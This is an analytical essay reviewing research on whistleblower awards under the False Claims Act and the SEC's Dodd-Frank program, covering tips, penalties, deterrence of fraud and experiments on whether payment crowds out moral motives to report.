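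Dey and colleagues interpret the results as evidence against the two main criticisms of awards. If larger awards mainly attracted baseless suits, the government should have investigated suits for less time and joined a smaller share of them. If larger awards led employees to bypass their employers, fewer relators should have complained internally first. The estimated effect on internal reporting is close to zero. In the version with the most economic data, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.5 percentage points to a rise of 3.3, which makes a large fall unlikely, at least among people who eventually sued.

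### How far to trust the experiment

The improvement in quality seems implausibly large. Suppose a group of districts would have received 100 suits without a ruling, of which 18.5 would have settled. With the ruling, they would receive 107 suits, and about 23 would settle. If the improvement came only from the seven additional suits, those suits produced about 4.5 settlements, a success rate of 65%, which is more than three times the average. It is hard to see why people who needed a larger award to come forward would have had such strong cases.

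Part of the explanation may be that the rulings changed what happened to suits people would have filed anyway. *Killingsworth* made it easier to settle without the government's approval and gave the government a reason to intervene. Settlement and intervention rates could therefore both rise without any improvement in the relators' information. To test whether the Justice Department had simply become more active in the affected districts, Dey and colleagues looked at the cases it started itself and found significantly smaller changes. But cases without a relator could not have reacted to *Killingsworth*, so this test cannot rule out that the ruling changed how existing suits were handled.

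The study's handling of districts with no suits probably also explains part of the results. In at least a quarter of the observations, the average investigation length is zero, apparently because nobody filed a suit in that district that year. On the logarithmic scale, going from zero to a typical investigation of around 400 days is an increase of about 6. A ruling that raised the share of districts with at least one suit by six percentage points would therefore produce the whole estimated increase of 0.365, even if no investigation took longer. The intervention and settlement rates also appear to be counted as zero where there were no suits, and the same six-point change could explain around half of the increase in each.

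Even a real increase in the length of investigations would be an ambiguous sign of quality. Dey and colleagues point out that the Justice Department investigates for longer in the cases it eventually joins, presumably because it is building a case it expects to win. But larger claims might also take longer to investigate than smaller ones of equal merit, and more suits could create a backlog if the number of government lawyers stays the same.

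The three rulings also provide less independent evidence than they seem to. The data begin in 1994, the year of *Killingsworth*, and contain almost nothing from before that ruling, so the Ninth Circuit estimate depends mainly on what changed after the advantage ended in 2001. Dey and colleagues describe *Tyson* as a Seventh Circuit decision, but the opinion they cite is from a trial court in Illinois, which does not bind other courts. Publicity about the opinion may have encouraged relators, but it did not change the law across the circuit's three states. *Larry Reed* provides the cleanest evidence of the three, with eight years of data before the ruling and ten after.

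The small number of circuits is also a statistical problem. Dey and colleagues rightly allowed for districts in the same circuit tending to move together, but there are only 12 circuits, and three of them had a ruling. Standard errors based on so few groups are often too small, and the one for intervention, 0.4 points, probably is, because the estimate relies on only three rulings.

Relators may also have moved their suits instead of filing more of them. The law lets a relator sue wherever the defendant does business, so someone suing a national company could have chosen a friendlier circuit. Dey and colleagues found no fall in suits elsewhere, and argue that the cost of traveling to a distant court limits this practice. But a fall would have been almost impossible to detect. The districts never affected by a ruling received more than 3,600 suits during the study, so even if all of the 50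 to 70 additional suits had come from them, their total would have fallen by less than 2%.

Many suits are missing from the study because they were still under seal when the data were collected. The Justice Department counted about 7,900 qui tam suits for the same years, so the study covers around 65% of them, and only 88 of the 655 filed in 2012. If the rulings did lengthen investigations, more suits from the affected districts would be missing because they were still sealed. The true increase in suits would then be larger than 6.9%, and the study would understate the effect of awards.

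The experiment is moderate evidence that more valuable awards bring somewhat more suits. A large increase in bad suits seems unlikely, since intervention and settlement rates did not appear to fall. The evidence that suits get better is much weaker.

The experiment also does not show what happens when a government first offers an award. Relators in every circuit could already expect a share of the recovery, and the rulings only made that share more valuable in some circuits. People who would sue for a normal award had presumably already done so. Introducing a reward could have a much larger effect than improving a generous one. It could also affect motives differently, because the people in this study were already being offered money.

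### Frauds that employees exposed in health care and elsewhere

Congress applied the 1986 changes to the whole country at once, so there was no circuit without awards to use as a comparison. Dyck and colleagues instead compared health care with other industries. The government pays for much of American health care, so fraud there is likely to involve false claims for public money, and employees can often file a qui tam suit. In most other industries, a company that deceives its investors has not taken money from the government, and before Dodd-Frank an employee who exposed the deception would usually have earned nothing.

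Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care companies and 14% of those in other industries. Across all industries they exposed 17%, more than any other group, including auditors (10%) and the SEC (7%). The gap between health care and other industries is far larger than the effect of the court rulings, and it concerns the more important question of whether an award is available at all.

However, the comparison is based on very few cases. Employees exposed 27 frauds in total, so the percentages imply that the health care group contained fewer than 20 frauds, of which employees exposed about seven. If they exposed seven out of 17, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 65%. That whole range is above 14%, but the difference could be modest or very large.

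Health care also differs from other industries in ways unrelated to awards. Many employees handle patient records and bills, so a nurse or billing clerk may notice that a hospital is charging for treatment it did not provide, whereas only a few people in a company's finance department may be able to see that its accounts are false. Nurses and doctors also have skills that other employers need, so they could find it easier to get new jobs after reporting. Either difference would lead to more reports by employees even without the False Claims Act.

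The percentages also describe only who exposed the frauds that came to light and do not measure how many remained hidden. If journalists and financial analysts are worse at detecting fraud in hospitals than in banks, employees would account for a larger share in health care even if they were no more willing to speak up. A causal test would have to follow similar companies before and after awards became available to their employees, which the comparison between industries does not do. The comparison is consistent with a large effect of awards, but it cannot separate that effect from the nature of the work.

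### What Medicare saved after successful suits

Neither study measures how much a report is worth to the public. Settlements are an incomplete measure because a suit may also lead the defendant and other companies to stop a practice. Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud*, estimated the savings from such changes for Medicare, the federal health insurance program for people over 65 and people with disabilities. The final version of this causal study appeared in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in September 2025.

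He examined four groups of successful suits, involving dozens of cases and hundreds of defendants in total. The suits concerned Botox, a spinal procedure called kyphoplasty, unnecessary hospital admissions, and outlier payments, which are extra payments to hospitals for unusually expensive patients. For each group, he looked at all Medicare spending on the type of care the relators had challenged, including payments to providers nobody had sued.

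To measure the savings from the suits, Leder-Luis had to estimate what Medicare would have spent without them. He used synthetic control, combining spending on types of care unaffected by the suits into a weighted average that followed the same path as the challenged spending before the relators sued. The estimated saving is the gap between the later path of this average and actual spending. Because fraudulent spending often grows unusually fast, there may be no similar growth elsewhere at the same time. He therefore also used types of care that had grown similarly in other years, and shifted them in time to line up with the challenged spending.

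In the five years after relators filed the suits, Medicare spent an estimated $18.9 billion less than it otherwise would have, even after accounting for any increase in spending on substitute treatments. Settlements in the same cases came to $1.9 billion, so the estimated savings were about ten times the amount recovered. This ratio varied widely among the four groups, and Leder-Luis also gives an average of 6.8, which is lower because it counts each group equally regardless of size.

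The total probably depends heavily on the estimate for outlier payments, so an error there would affect it far more than errors in the other estimates. Graphs on a poster by Leder-Luis show outlier payments of hundreds of millions of dollars a month, whereas spending on Botox is at most a few million.

Leder-Luis estimated that the courts, the Justice Department and the health department together spent less than $108.5 million on whistleblower cases in 2018. This excludes what defendants and relators spent on lawyers. A tenth of the $18.9 billion in savings would cover 17 years of this federal spending. Relators' awards, which are a transfer rather than a cost to society, would add $285 million to $475 million at the usual 15% to 25% of the $1.9 billion.

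Other research also suggests that enforcement changes what hospitals do. Leder-Luis reports that Howard and Desai found that hospitals under investigation performed fewer angioplasties, which open blocked arteries, and that Howard and McCarthy found that enforcement reduced the overuse of implanted heart devices.

However, a hospital that fears a lawsuit may also stop providing treatment that patients need, and the method would count those savings as a benefit. Leder-Luis checked the health of kyphoplasty patients and found no evidence of harm, but kyphoplasty is only one of the four types of care.

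Because suits are filed under seal, providers usually learn of them only when investigators demand records or interview staff. If spending starts to fall soon after the filing, something else may have contributed, such as a government audit or a change in Medicare's payment rules. Relators may also sue when a scheme has grown large enough to attract attention from others. Comparing the spending with that on other types of care can't fully rule out these explanations.

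Leder-Luis chose some of the largest successful suits, so the same ratio can't be applied to all $61.0 billion in qui tam settlements and judgments. Many smaller suits concern a single clinic or contractor and may change nobody else's behavior. But his $18.9 billion estimate excludes any effect on types of fraud that the relators did not identify. For example, a billing company that reads about a large kyphoplasty settlement might become more careful about everything it submits.

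He compares Medicare spending after certain suits with an estimate of spending without them, but he does not estimate how many of the relators would have come forward for a smaller award or none. This is the most important limit on what his results show about awards. If all of these relators would have reported anyway, the suits would be just as valuable, but none of that value would be due to the awards. The court-ruling experiment suggests that money brings in some additional relators, but they filed marginal suits in a few circuits, and nobody knows whether those suits resembled the large Medicare cases.

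A weakness of the Act is that it pays relators a share of what the government recovers for past fraud but nothing for the future losses their reports prevent. Suppose one employee reports a billing scheme in its first month, when it has cost Medicare $100,000, and another reports a similar scheme after it has cost $10 million. The first report may save far more, but even with triple damages, a 20% share of the recovery would be only $60,000, compared with $6 million for the second. The smaller award would not compensate many employees for risking their jobs. A larger percentage would help only a little, because the recovery is so small.

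## SEC evidence on tips, enforcement and deterrence

The SEC's program does not allow a comparison like the one Dey and colleagues made between federal circuits, because Dodd-Frank applied to all public American companies at almost the same time. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, note that this makes it hard to find companies the program did not affect.

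The other obstacle is that the SEC keeps tips secret and does not disclose whether a whistleblower contributed to a particular case. Researchers therefore can't read the tips to judge their quality, count how many came from insiders or trace what happened to the people who sent them. They have had to rely on yearly totals, the results of enforcement cases and signs that executives became more careful.

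### Tips without the two most prolific filers

The SEC received about 3,000 tips in fiscal 2012, the program's first full year, and about 27,000 in fiscal 2025, according to its annual reports. Much of this increase came from two people, who sent nearly 7,000 tips in fiscal 2023 and over 14,000 in fiscal 2024, according to Law360's *Evaluating the SEC's Rising Whistleblower Denial Rate* (2025). The SEC attributes about 12,000 of the fiscal 2025 tips to the same two people.

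| Fiscal year | All tips | From the two filers | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3,000 | – | – |
| 2015 | 3,900 | – | – |
| 2018 | 5,300 | – | – |
| 2020 | 6,900 | – | – |
| 2021 | 12,200 | – | – |
| 2022 | 12,300 | – | – |
| 2023 | 18,354 | 7,000 | 11,000 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | 14,000 | 11,000 |
| 2025 | 27,000 | 12,000 | 15,000 |

The published total of tips doubled between 2022 and 2024, but excluding prolific filers, the 2024 count was slightly lower than the 2022 total. In 2025 the published total rose by only 8%, while tips from everyone else rose by more than a third. Prolific filers may have inflated some of the earlier counts too, in which case tips from everyone else have grown more since then than it appears.

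Awards are unlikely to explain the 2025 jump in whistleblower tips. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that the SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals that year, nearly 19% more than the year before. Subtracting whistleblower tips leaves about 20,000 in 2024 and 27,000 in 2025, an increase of about a third. These other submissions therefore grew almost as fast as whistleblower tips, which suggests a common cause, such as more fraud or easier ways to write a complaint.

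The earlier growth also has several possible explanations. In 2018, the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* that Dodd-Frank protects people from retaliation only if they report to the SEC. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* (2018), thought the ruling was partly responsible for that year's record number of tips. An employee who had complained only to a manager now had a reason to contact the SEC, even with no interest in an award. Tips nearly doubled between 2020 and 2021, during the pandemic, when many people started trading stocks and cryptocurrencies for the first time.

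Some of the tips may also have replaced ordinary complaints. The SEC took complaints from the public before 2011, and a person who would have complained anyway now has a reason to use the whistleblower form, since only tips submitted on that form are eligible for an award. The number of tips can therefore rise without the SEC learning anything new.

Many tips probably come from investors who think they were cheated. In fiscal 2025, the most common subjects were market manipulation (28%) and offering fraud (27%), which is selling investments under false pretenses. Only 11% of tips, or about 3,000, concerned companies' disclosures and accounts, the area where employees are most likely to have inside knowledge. Even if none of these came from the two prolific filers, disclosure and accounting tips would make up only a fifth of the tips from everyone else.

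Few SEC tips lead to an award. The SEC received about 108,000 tips through fiscal 2024, or about 87,000 without the two prolific filers' tips from 2023 and 2024. By then it had granted awards to just over 440 people, according to The D&O Diary, a blog about corporate liability. Excluding those two filers' tips, this is about one recipient for every 200 tips, although many of the recent tips could still lead to an award. In the study by Dey and colleagues, 18.5% of qui tam suits succeeded. Weak allegations are more common among SEC tips because sending one is free and requires no lawyer. An insider with documents would have much better odds than one in 200.

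### The fall in awards after 2023

If awards bring in tips, a large cut in awards should reduce the number of tips. Awards fell by 90% between fiscal 2023 and 2025, according to figures in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026). They partly recovered to more than $158 million in fiscal 2026, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026).

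| Fiscal year | Total awards | People | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

While awards fell by 90%, tips from everyone except the two prolific filers rose by about a third. This does not show that awards have no effect on reporting, because an award granted in 2025 usually rewards a tip sent years earlier, before the tipster could know that awards would fall. Someone deciding in 2025 whether to report has to guess how the SEC will treat claims several years later.

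News of the decline also came too late to influence most tips sent in fiscal 2025. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that the SEC was denying a record percentage of claims, and the fiscal year ended in September. Tips from fiscal 2026 onward are a better test, though changes in fraud and in the economy could still hide a moderate effect.

The totals also depend heavily on a few large awards. The record $279 million award made up nearly half of the 2023 total. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) records a $98 million award shared by two people. Without it, the 2024 total would have been $157 million, about the same as in 2026. The program may have changed less for a typical insider than the totals suggest.

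Figures from partway through a year are even less reliable, because the SEC grants many awards just before the fiscal year ends. By late July 2025, it had awarded only about $20 million, a third of the eventual total. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026, it denied all 24 claims it decided, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By 10 August, it had granted 27 awards worth more than $88 million, with nearly 90% of the money going to three people. These figures put the average award at about $3.3 million, well above the 2025 average, although Wang described it as a historic low. The SEC granted more than half of its 65 awards for fiscal 2026 in the remaining seven weeks.

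Delay probably caused part of the fall in 2025. SEC staff made 82 preliminary recommendations for awards that year, but the Commission granted awards to 48 people. Sean McKessy, the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office and now a lawyer for whistleblowers, saw reason for "cautious optimism" in Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026). The increase in 2026 supports his view.

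The SEC also appears to have become stricter about granting awards. It approved about 13% of claims in fiscal 2025 through July, compared with 37% the year before, according to Bloomberg figures in The D&O Diary. It granted no awards in a run of 31 orders between April and July 2025. In May 2025 it refused an award to people who had gone to the press before going to the SEC, although it had sometimes waived the relevant rule in the past. Bloomberg suggested that new leadership and staff cuts might have contributed.

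The denial rate is a poor measure of how much the SEC pays. About 75% of its final orders in 2023 were denials, according to Law360, even though its awards were highest that year. Denials can also rise because more people file claims that have no chance of succeeding. The SEC invites claims for every covered action, even if no whistleblower was involved. Between 2022 and 2025, for example, it brought 84 cases against financial firms over staff doing business on private messaging apps. Most such cases start with the SEC's own examinations, so few people who apply for awards in them are eligible.

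Future awards also depend on how much the SEC collects, and that amount is shrinking. In fiscal 2026, the SEC brought 348 enforcement actions, with $1.095 billion in money ordered (SEC, 2026). That was 22% fewer actions than the year before, according to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*. Even if tips had contributed to every case and the SEC collected every dollar, awards at the maximum 30% would come to about $330 million, little more than half the 2023 total. Awards the SEC pays on related cases by other agencies could add to this. In the earlier inequality, fewer cases and stricter rules reduce p, the chance of being paid, even though the award percentages have not changed.

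### Penalties in cases with whistleblowers

The number of tips is a poor measure of whether they are useful. Call, Martin and colleagues provide the main evidence on their usefulness in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018). They matched government records of employees' allegations with all federal enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation, meaning false company accounts. In cases with a whistleblower, regulators began enforcement proceedings sooner, companies and employees received higher penalties, and executives received longer prison sentences.

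*The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version, attracted attention for its large estimates. Compliance Week, a trade publication, reported that whistleblowers increased penalties by 30% and nearly doubled prison sentences. The 30% seems to be the share of all penalties from 1978 to 2012 that the draft attributed to whistleblowers, $21.27 billion out of $70.13 billion. If so, the increase in the cases they took part in would be much larger than 30%. The legal news site JD Supra, describing the same research, gives a lower figure for the penalties attributed to whistleblowers, just over $16 billion, and counts 145 cases with at least one whistleblower. With so much money spread over so few cases, a handful of enormous frauds could have a large influence on the result.

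JD Supra also reports that cases with whistleblowers took ten months longer, possibly because whistleblowers gave investigators more to check. This can be consistent with the finding that proceedings began sooner, since a case can start early and still take a long time to finish.

The main difficulty is selection, because whistleblowers may be more common in cases that would have ended in heavy penalties anyway. Suppose there are ten large frauds with penalties of $100 million each and ten small ones with penalties of $10 million each. Employees report five of the large frauds and one of the small ones, and their reports do not affect the penalties. The average penalty is still $85 million in the cases with a whistleblower and about $42 million in the others, so whistleblowers appear to double penalties. Such selection is plausible because more employees are likely to know about a large fraud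 and to be upset by it.

Call and colleagues adjusted for differences between cases, such as the number and type of violations. This helps, but cases with the same charges can still differ in how much investors lost and how strong the evidence is. The adjustment could also hide part of a real effect. If a whistleblower's documents reveal three extra violations, comparing the case only with others that have the same number of violations leaves out the effect of revealing those three.

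Even if whistleblowers did cause the higher penalties, the study does not test the effect of awards. Almost all of its cases came before the SEC's program could have influenced them, so most of the whistleblowers reported without the prospect of an SEC award. The results suggest that information from employees is valuable to regulators, but not whether people who report because of awards have equally good information.

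### Which violations bring in the money

The types of cases that lead to large sanctions also affect what the program rewards. In an article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Jochnowitz, Singer and Birjandi used AI to classify 3,149 award-eligible SEC enforcement actions from 2011 to 2025, with sanctions totaling $55.8 billion.

| Violation | Sanctions in cases that include it | Share of total |
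|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate books and records | $33.3 billion | 60% |
| Breach of fiduciary duty | $25.9 billion | 46% |
| False or misleading statements | $18.3 billion | 33% |
| Market manipulation | $6 billion | 11% |
| Insider trading | $666 million | 1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many cases involve several violations. A fiduciary duty is an obligation to act in someone else's interests, such as a fund manager's duty to clients. Jochnowitz and colleagues point out that the largest categories leave records inside a company, where an employee can find them. Market manipulation may be visible only to someone who compares trading across several exchanges. The researchers suspect a feedback loop in which tips about familiar violations build the SEC's expertise, making similar cases easier to bring.

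The data fit this explanation but support it only weakly. The totals include many cases in which whistleblowers played no part, such as those over private messaging apps, which account for $5.8 billion. The $1 million threshold also excludes many cases against individual traders, which partly explains the low figure for insider trading. Jochnowitz and colleagues acknowledge these limits and disclose that they work for a law firm that represents whistleblowers.

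The subjects of the tips also count against a simple version of the feedback loop. The SEC already receives many tips about market manipulation. Even before the two prolific filers became so active, it had received more of them than tips about insider trading, and there were 1,670 of those in the program's early years. If manipulation still produces few large sanctions, the reason may be that outsiders' tips contain little evidence or that these cases are hard to prove, and larger awards would not solve either problem.

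However, awards based on sanctions give insiders a stronger reason to report violations that lead to large fines than to report violations that do the most harm. The average sanction was $58.8 million in books-and-records cases and $26.4 million in cases over misleading statements. If the chance of success is the same, reporting a books-and-records violation offers more than twice the expected award, even if the misleading statements cost investors more.

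### Whether the threat of a tip deters fraud

A whistleblower program can deter fraud without receiving any tips if executives fear that an employee will report them. To measure this deterrence, Berger and Lee identified companies whose employees could already earn awards before Dodd-Frank. Seventeen states had passed false claims laws that could reward a person for exposing accounting fraud at any company in which the state's pension fund had invested. Dodd-Frank should have changed less for these companies than for companies in which none of these states' funds had invested.

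Berger and Lee used data on more than 1,800 companies to compare how companies already exposed to state awards and newly exposed companies changed between 2008 and 2014. Nobody can count undetected frauds, so they used the F-score, which estimates the risk that a company's accounts contain a serious misstatement. The score is based on the quality of the company's accounts, its performance and how much money it raises from outside. Suppose the estimated risk starts at 5% in both groups, then falls to 4.5% in the companies already exposed and to 3.7% in the newly exposed ones. The newly exposed companies would have improved by an extra 0.8 percentage points, which is 16% of the original risk.

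Estimates of the reduction in accounting fraud range from 12% to 22%, depending on the calculation, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Berger teaches. These are relative reductions, so if 5% of companies would otherwise commit accounting fraud, the program would prevent it at roughly one company in every 90 to 170.

This is the best available evidence that the SEC's program deters fraud, but it relies on the F-score, which can fall because a company raises less money from investors, even if its executives are no more honest. The comparison also begins during the financial crisis, when companies' performance and need for money were changing quickly. If companies in state pension portfolios were larger or more stable than the others, the two groups could have recovered differently for reasons unrelated to whistleblowers.

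The design also assumes that executives knew about the state laws and took them seriously. If they did not, the threat was equally new to both groups, and something else must explain the difference between them. But Dodd-Frank probably also deterred some fraud at companies already exposed to state awards. The method subtracts that effect, so it could understate the program's full impact.

An earlier version of the research produced smaller estimates. In her 2017 dissertation, Lee compared states that adopted their laws at different times between 1987 and 2010, and found that exposure to such a law reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7%. This comparison is less likely to be distorted by the financial crisis because it covers more than two decades. Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* reports that she found an effect of similar size for the SEC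 program, along with a 5% fall in audit fees after companies became exposed to state laws. Auditors may charge less when they see less risk of fraud. The published study of Dodd-Frank, however, found no significant change in audit fees. Fraud risk fell in all versions of the research, but the estimates range from 7% to 22% depending on the method.

In a separate study, *Do the SEC Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting?* (2017, final version 2023), Wiedman and Zhu concluded that the program reduced aggressive accounting. One of their measures, which they describe in the CLS Blue Sky Blog post *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018), uses accruals, the part of a company's profit that it has recorded but not yet received or paid in cash. If a company books a sale in December and the customer pays in March, the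 sale counts toward December's profit as an accrual. A statistical model predicts normal changes in accruals from cash flows, revenue and the amount of property and equipment. Unusually large accruals may mean that executives are inflating profits, but they can also come from a real change in the business. Because the F-score also relies partly on accruals, this study is not fully independent confirmation of Berger and Lee's result.

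*A Lobbying Approach to Evaluating the Whistleblower Provisions* (Baloria, Marquardt and Wiedman, 2015) studied companies that had lobbied against the program, treating their opposition as a sign that it was most likely to affect them. They said the program would undermine their internal reporting systems, but their systems were weaker than those of similar companies. Their share prices tended to rise when the program became more likely to pass, so investors seem to have expected it to help shareholders. American companies in general also did better than foreign ones around 21 key dates. Other news about Dodd-Frank may have contributed, because the whistleblower program was a small part of a large law.

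Raleigh (2020), in *The Deterrent Effect of Whistleblowing on Insider Trading*, a University of Minnesota dissertation, applied this idea to executives and other corporate insiders who trade their own company's stock. Such trading is legal unless they use important nonpublic information. Purchases based on that information should be unusually profitable, so a fall in insiders' profits may be a sign of deterrence. Raleigh compared returns over the 180 days after each purchase, adjusted for market movements, before and after Dodd-Frank.

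| Group expected to be most affected | Change in daily profit compared with other insiders |
|---|---|
| Companies that lobbied against the program | −0.06 points |
| Industries with substantial lobbying | −0.10 points |
| Companies with weak internal reporting systems | −0.03 points |
| Companies whose shares rose when the program passed | −0.06 points |

A difference of 0.06 percentage points a day adds up to between 8% and 11% over the period, depending on whether the 180 days include weekends. Among companies that lobbied, the fall was larger (0.08 points) where internal reporting was weak and not significant where it was strong. One would expect this pattern if the program worked by giving employees somewhere else to report when their employer ignored them. Corporate insiders also became less likely to sell shares shortly before news that investors received badly.

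The results are suggestive, but companies that lobby are not a random group, and their executives may have faced more attention from regulators and the press after the crisis for other reasons. Profitable trades can also result from good judgment, so lower profits do not prove that illegal trading fell. Insider trading cases account for a small share of sanctions, which is compatible with Raleigh's finding because effective deterrence would leave fewer cases to punish.

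None of these studies can separate the effect of awards from that of the rest of the program. Dodd-Frank also strengthened protection against retaliation and allowed anonymous tips, so executives may have become more careful partly because reporting was less risky for employees.

### Why deterrence would reduce the number of tips

The number of accurate tips depends on how many violations occur and what share of them people report:

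tips = violations × share reported

Suppose employees report 10% of 1,000 frauds a year, which produces 100 tips. A reward program then raises the share to 15%. If executives do not react, tips rise to 150. But if the greater risk of exposure persuades executives to abandon 400 of the frauds, employees report 90 of the remaining 600. Tips fall by 10%, even though employees are 50% more likely to report a fraud and unreported frauds drop from 900 to 510.

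A successful program could therefore receive more tips, fewer or the same number. If Dodd-Frank reduced accounting fraud by 12% to 22%, as Berger and Lee estimate, the share of frauds that people report would have to rise by about 14% to 28% to keep the number of tips constant. Cutting awards might make each witness less likely to report but also encourage more fraud, so a stable number of tips after a cut would not prove that awards are useless.

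The yearly totals are too crude to show either effect. The SEC received about 3,000 tips about companies' disclosures and accounts in fiscal 2025. If accounting fraud fell by 22% and people remained equally likely to report it, the SEC would receive about 650 fewer tips. That is about 4% of the 15,000 tips from everyone except the two prolific filers, and far smaller than the usual year-to-year change.

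## Whether payment strengthens or displaces moral motives

The inequality for an insider's decision adds the expected award to M, the moral value of reporting, as though the award had no effect on M. Critics of awards argue that offering money may weaken the sense of duty that would otherwise lead someone to report a fraud, an effect that economists and psychologists call crowding out. Underhill writes in *Money That Costs Too Much* that legal scholars in a range of fields worry that rewards undermine motives such as professionalism and civic duty.

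### What crowding out would predict

Suppose the offer of an award reduces M by an amount K. The offer then strengthens a person's reasons to report only if the expected award is worth more than the motive it displaces:

d·p·s·S > K

An employee without company stock who values reporting at $50,000 and would lose $40,000 by doing it would report without any award. If the offer of money cuts that value to $20,000, the employee needs an expected award of more than $20,000 to report. The employee would therefore stay silent if the expected award were $10,000, but would still report if it were $30,000.

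If payment weakens moral motives, a small award could reduce reporting even if a large one increases it. People with strong moral motives can lose the most motivation this way. The effect on reporting is worst for people who hear about the program but cannot qualify for an award, because their moral motivation falls and no money replaces it.

M may fall because money turns a question of right and wrong into a calculation, or because whistleblowers worry that others will see them as greedy. Some people may also think it wrong to accept money for harming a colleague. But M could rise, because a government that pays for reports also signals that it approves of them.

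### Experiments in which rewards increased reporting

Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, tested rewards in a German university laboratory with 505 participants. They formed groups of five and gave each player 100 points, worth €5. One player could redivide the points, raising their own total and one other player's to 120, cutting a third player's to 60 and leaving the other two at 100. A player who knew about the change could pay 6 points to inform the only player who did not, who could then take points from the wrongdoer.

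Without a reward, 33% of potential informants chose to report. A 10-point reward raised the rate to 77%, and a 50-point reward raised it to 89%. Fines of the same sizes for staying silent raised it to 91% and 94%. Telling players that they had a duty to report raised the rate to 55%, although they gained nothing by obeying.

An informant who received the smaller reward gained only €0.20 after the cost of reporting. If small payments tend to displace moral motives, this reward should have reduced reporting, especially among players who were already willing to report without one.

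| Effect of the switch on the potential informant | No reward | 10 points | 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gained | 12% | 44% | 78% |
| Unaffected | 18% | 88% | 94% |
| Lost | 71% | 100% | 94% |

The players who had lost points were the most willing to report without a reward, and offering one did not discourage them. However, they may have wanted revenge more than justice, and each percentage is based on only 16 to 18 people. Schmolke and Utikal also avoided words such as "misconduct" in their instructions, and the players were strangers at computers with little reason to be loyal to each other.

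Other laboratory studies had similar results. In Breuer's experiment on tax evasion, larger rewards brought more reports, according to Spagnolo and Nyreröd. Stikeleather found that rewards also increased reporting of theft from an employer, as Schmolke and Utikal recount. Employees with higher wages or a stronger sense of moral obligation reported more often, so an employer had less to gain from adding a reward. This limits how much rewards can achieve, but it differs from crowding out, in which rewards reduce reporting.

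The experiment in *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) involved 471 people at a California university. To build some loyalty, the researchers first had teams of three work on puzzles and arithmetic for shared earnings. One member then became the manager and the other two became employees. The manager could break the rules to increase the whole team's earnings, but this cost each of six "members of the public" $1. An employee could pay $2.50 to report the manager, who then lost $7.

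In some sessions the whistleblower received a $5 reward, for a net gain of $2.50. The researchers also varied whether the public knew about its losses and whether it could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face. The table gives the share of employees willing to report.

| What the public knew and could do | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of its losses, no messages | 19% | 59% |
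| Unaware of its losses, could send messages | 9% | 40% |
| Aware of its losses, no messages | 23% | 21% |
| Aware of its losses, could send messages | 18% | 57% |

The reward raised reporting by 31 to 40 percentage points in three of the four conditions. When the public knew about its losses, the reward had no apparent effect without messages and a large effect with them. This is the opposite of what we would expect if employees had feared looking greedy, because the reward should then have worked less well when the public could judge them.

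Butler and colleagues suggest that crowding out may explain the exception. Employees might have felt a stronger moral motive when the public knew it was being harmed, and the reward might have displaced that motive. But unpaid reporting was only slightly higher in that condition than when the public was unaware (23% against 19%), so there is little sign of a stronger motive to displace. When the public knew, five of 22 employees reported without a reward and five of 24 with one. With so few people, the true effect could plausibly be 20 points in either direction.

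Employees in this experiment decided in advance what they would do if their manager broke the rules. Their choices could affect their earnings, but only about 8% of managers broke the rules, so most employees never faced an actual offense. Someone who has just discovered a real fraud may be angrier or more frightened than they were.

### Experiments in which rewards backfired

Berger, Perreault and Wainberg, in *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* (2017), tested how reward programs affect reporting when a whistleblower cannot qualify for an award. According to ASIS's *Whistleblowing* (2018), 166 graduate accounting students read descriptions of a fraud and estimated how likely a potential whistleblower was to report it. They rated reporting as more likely when the whistleblower would receive a reward. But when a program existed and the fraud was too small to qualify, they rated timely reporting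 as less likely than when there was no program. In Hellegaard's *Financial Awards Can Actually Discourage Whistleblowers* (2017), Wainberg attributes this to talk of money replacing the question of what is right with a "cost-benefit analysis."

The participants were predicting someone else's behavior in a fictional case, which is weak evidence of what a real employee would do. They rated the chance of a timely report, so lower ratings may partly reflect an expectation that the whistleblower would report late, not stay silent. Still, the finding is relevant to the SEC's $1 million threshold, since an employee who sees a small fraud may know about the awards and realize that this case won't earn one. The False Claims Act has no threshold, so it should cause less of this problem.

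Feldman and Lobel (2010) ran the largest survey experiment, reported in *The Incentives Matrix*. They asked each member of a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees to imagine discovering fraud by their employer under one of several legal systems. These systems used protection from retaliation, a high or low reward, a duty to report, or a fine for silence. They concluded that rewards reduce reporting in some cases.

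According to Schmolke and Utikal, people with a strong internal motive gave similar answers under every system, while people with a weak one were most willing to report if they faced a high reward or a fine. They consider the differences between the systems small and inconclusive for policy. They also note that people's stated willingness to report seems only weakly correlated with whether they do so.

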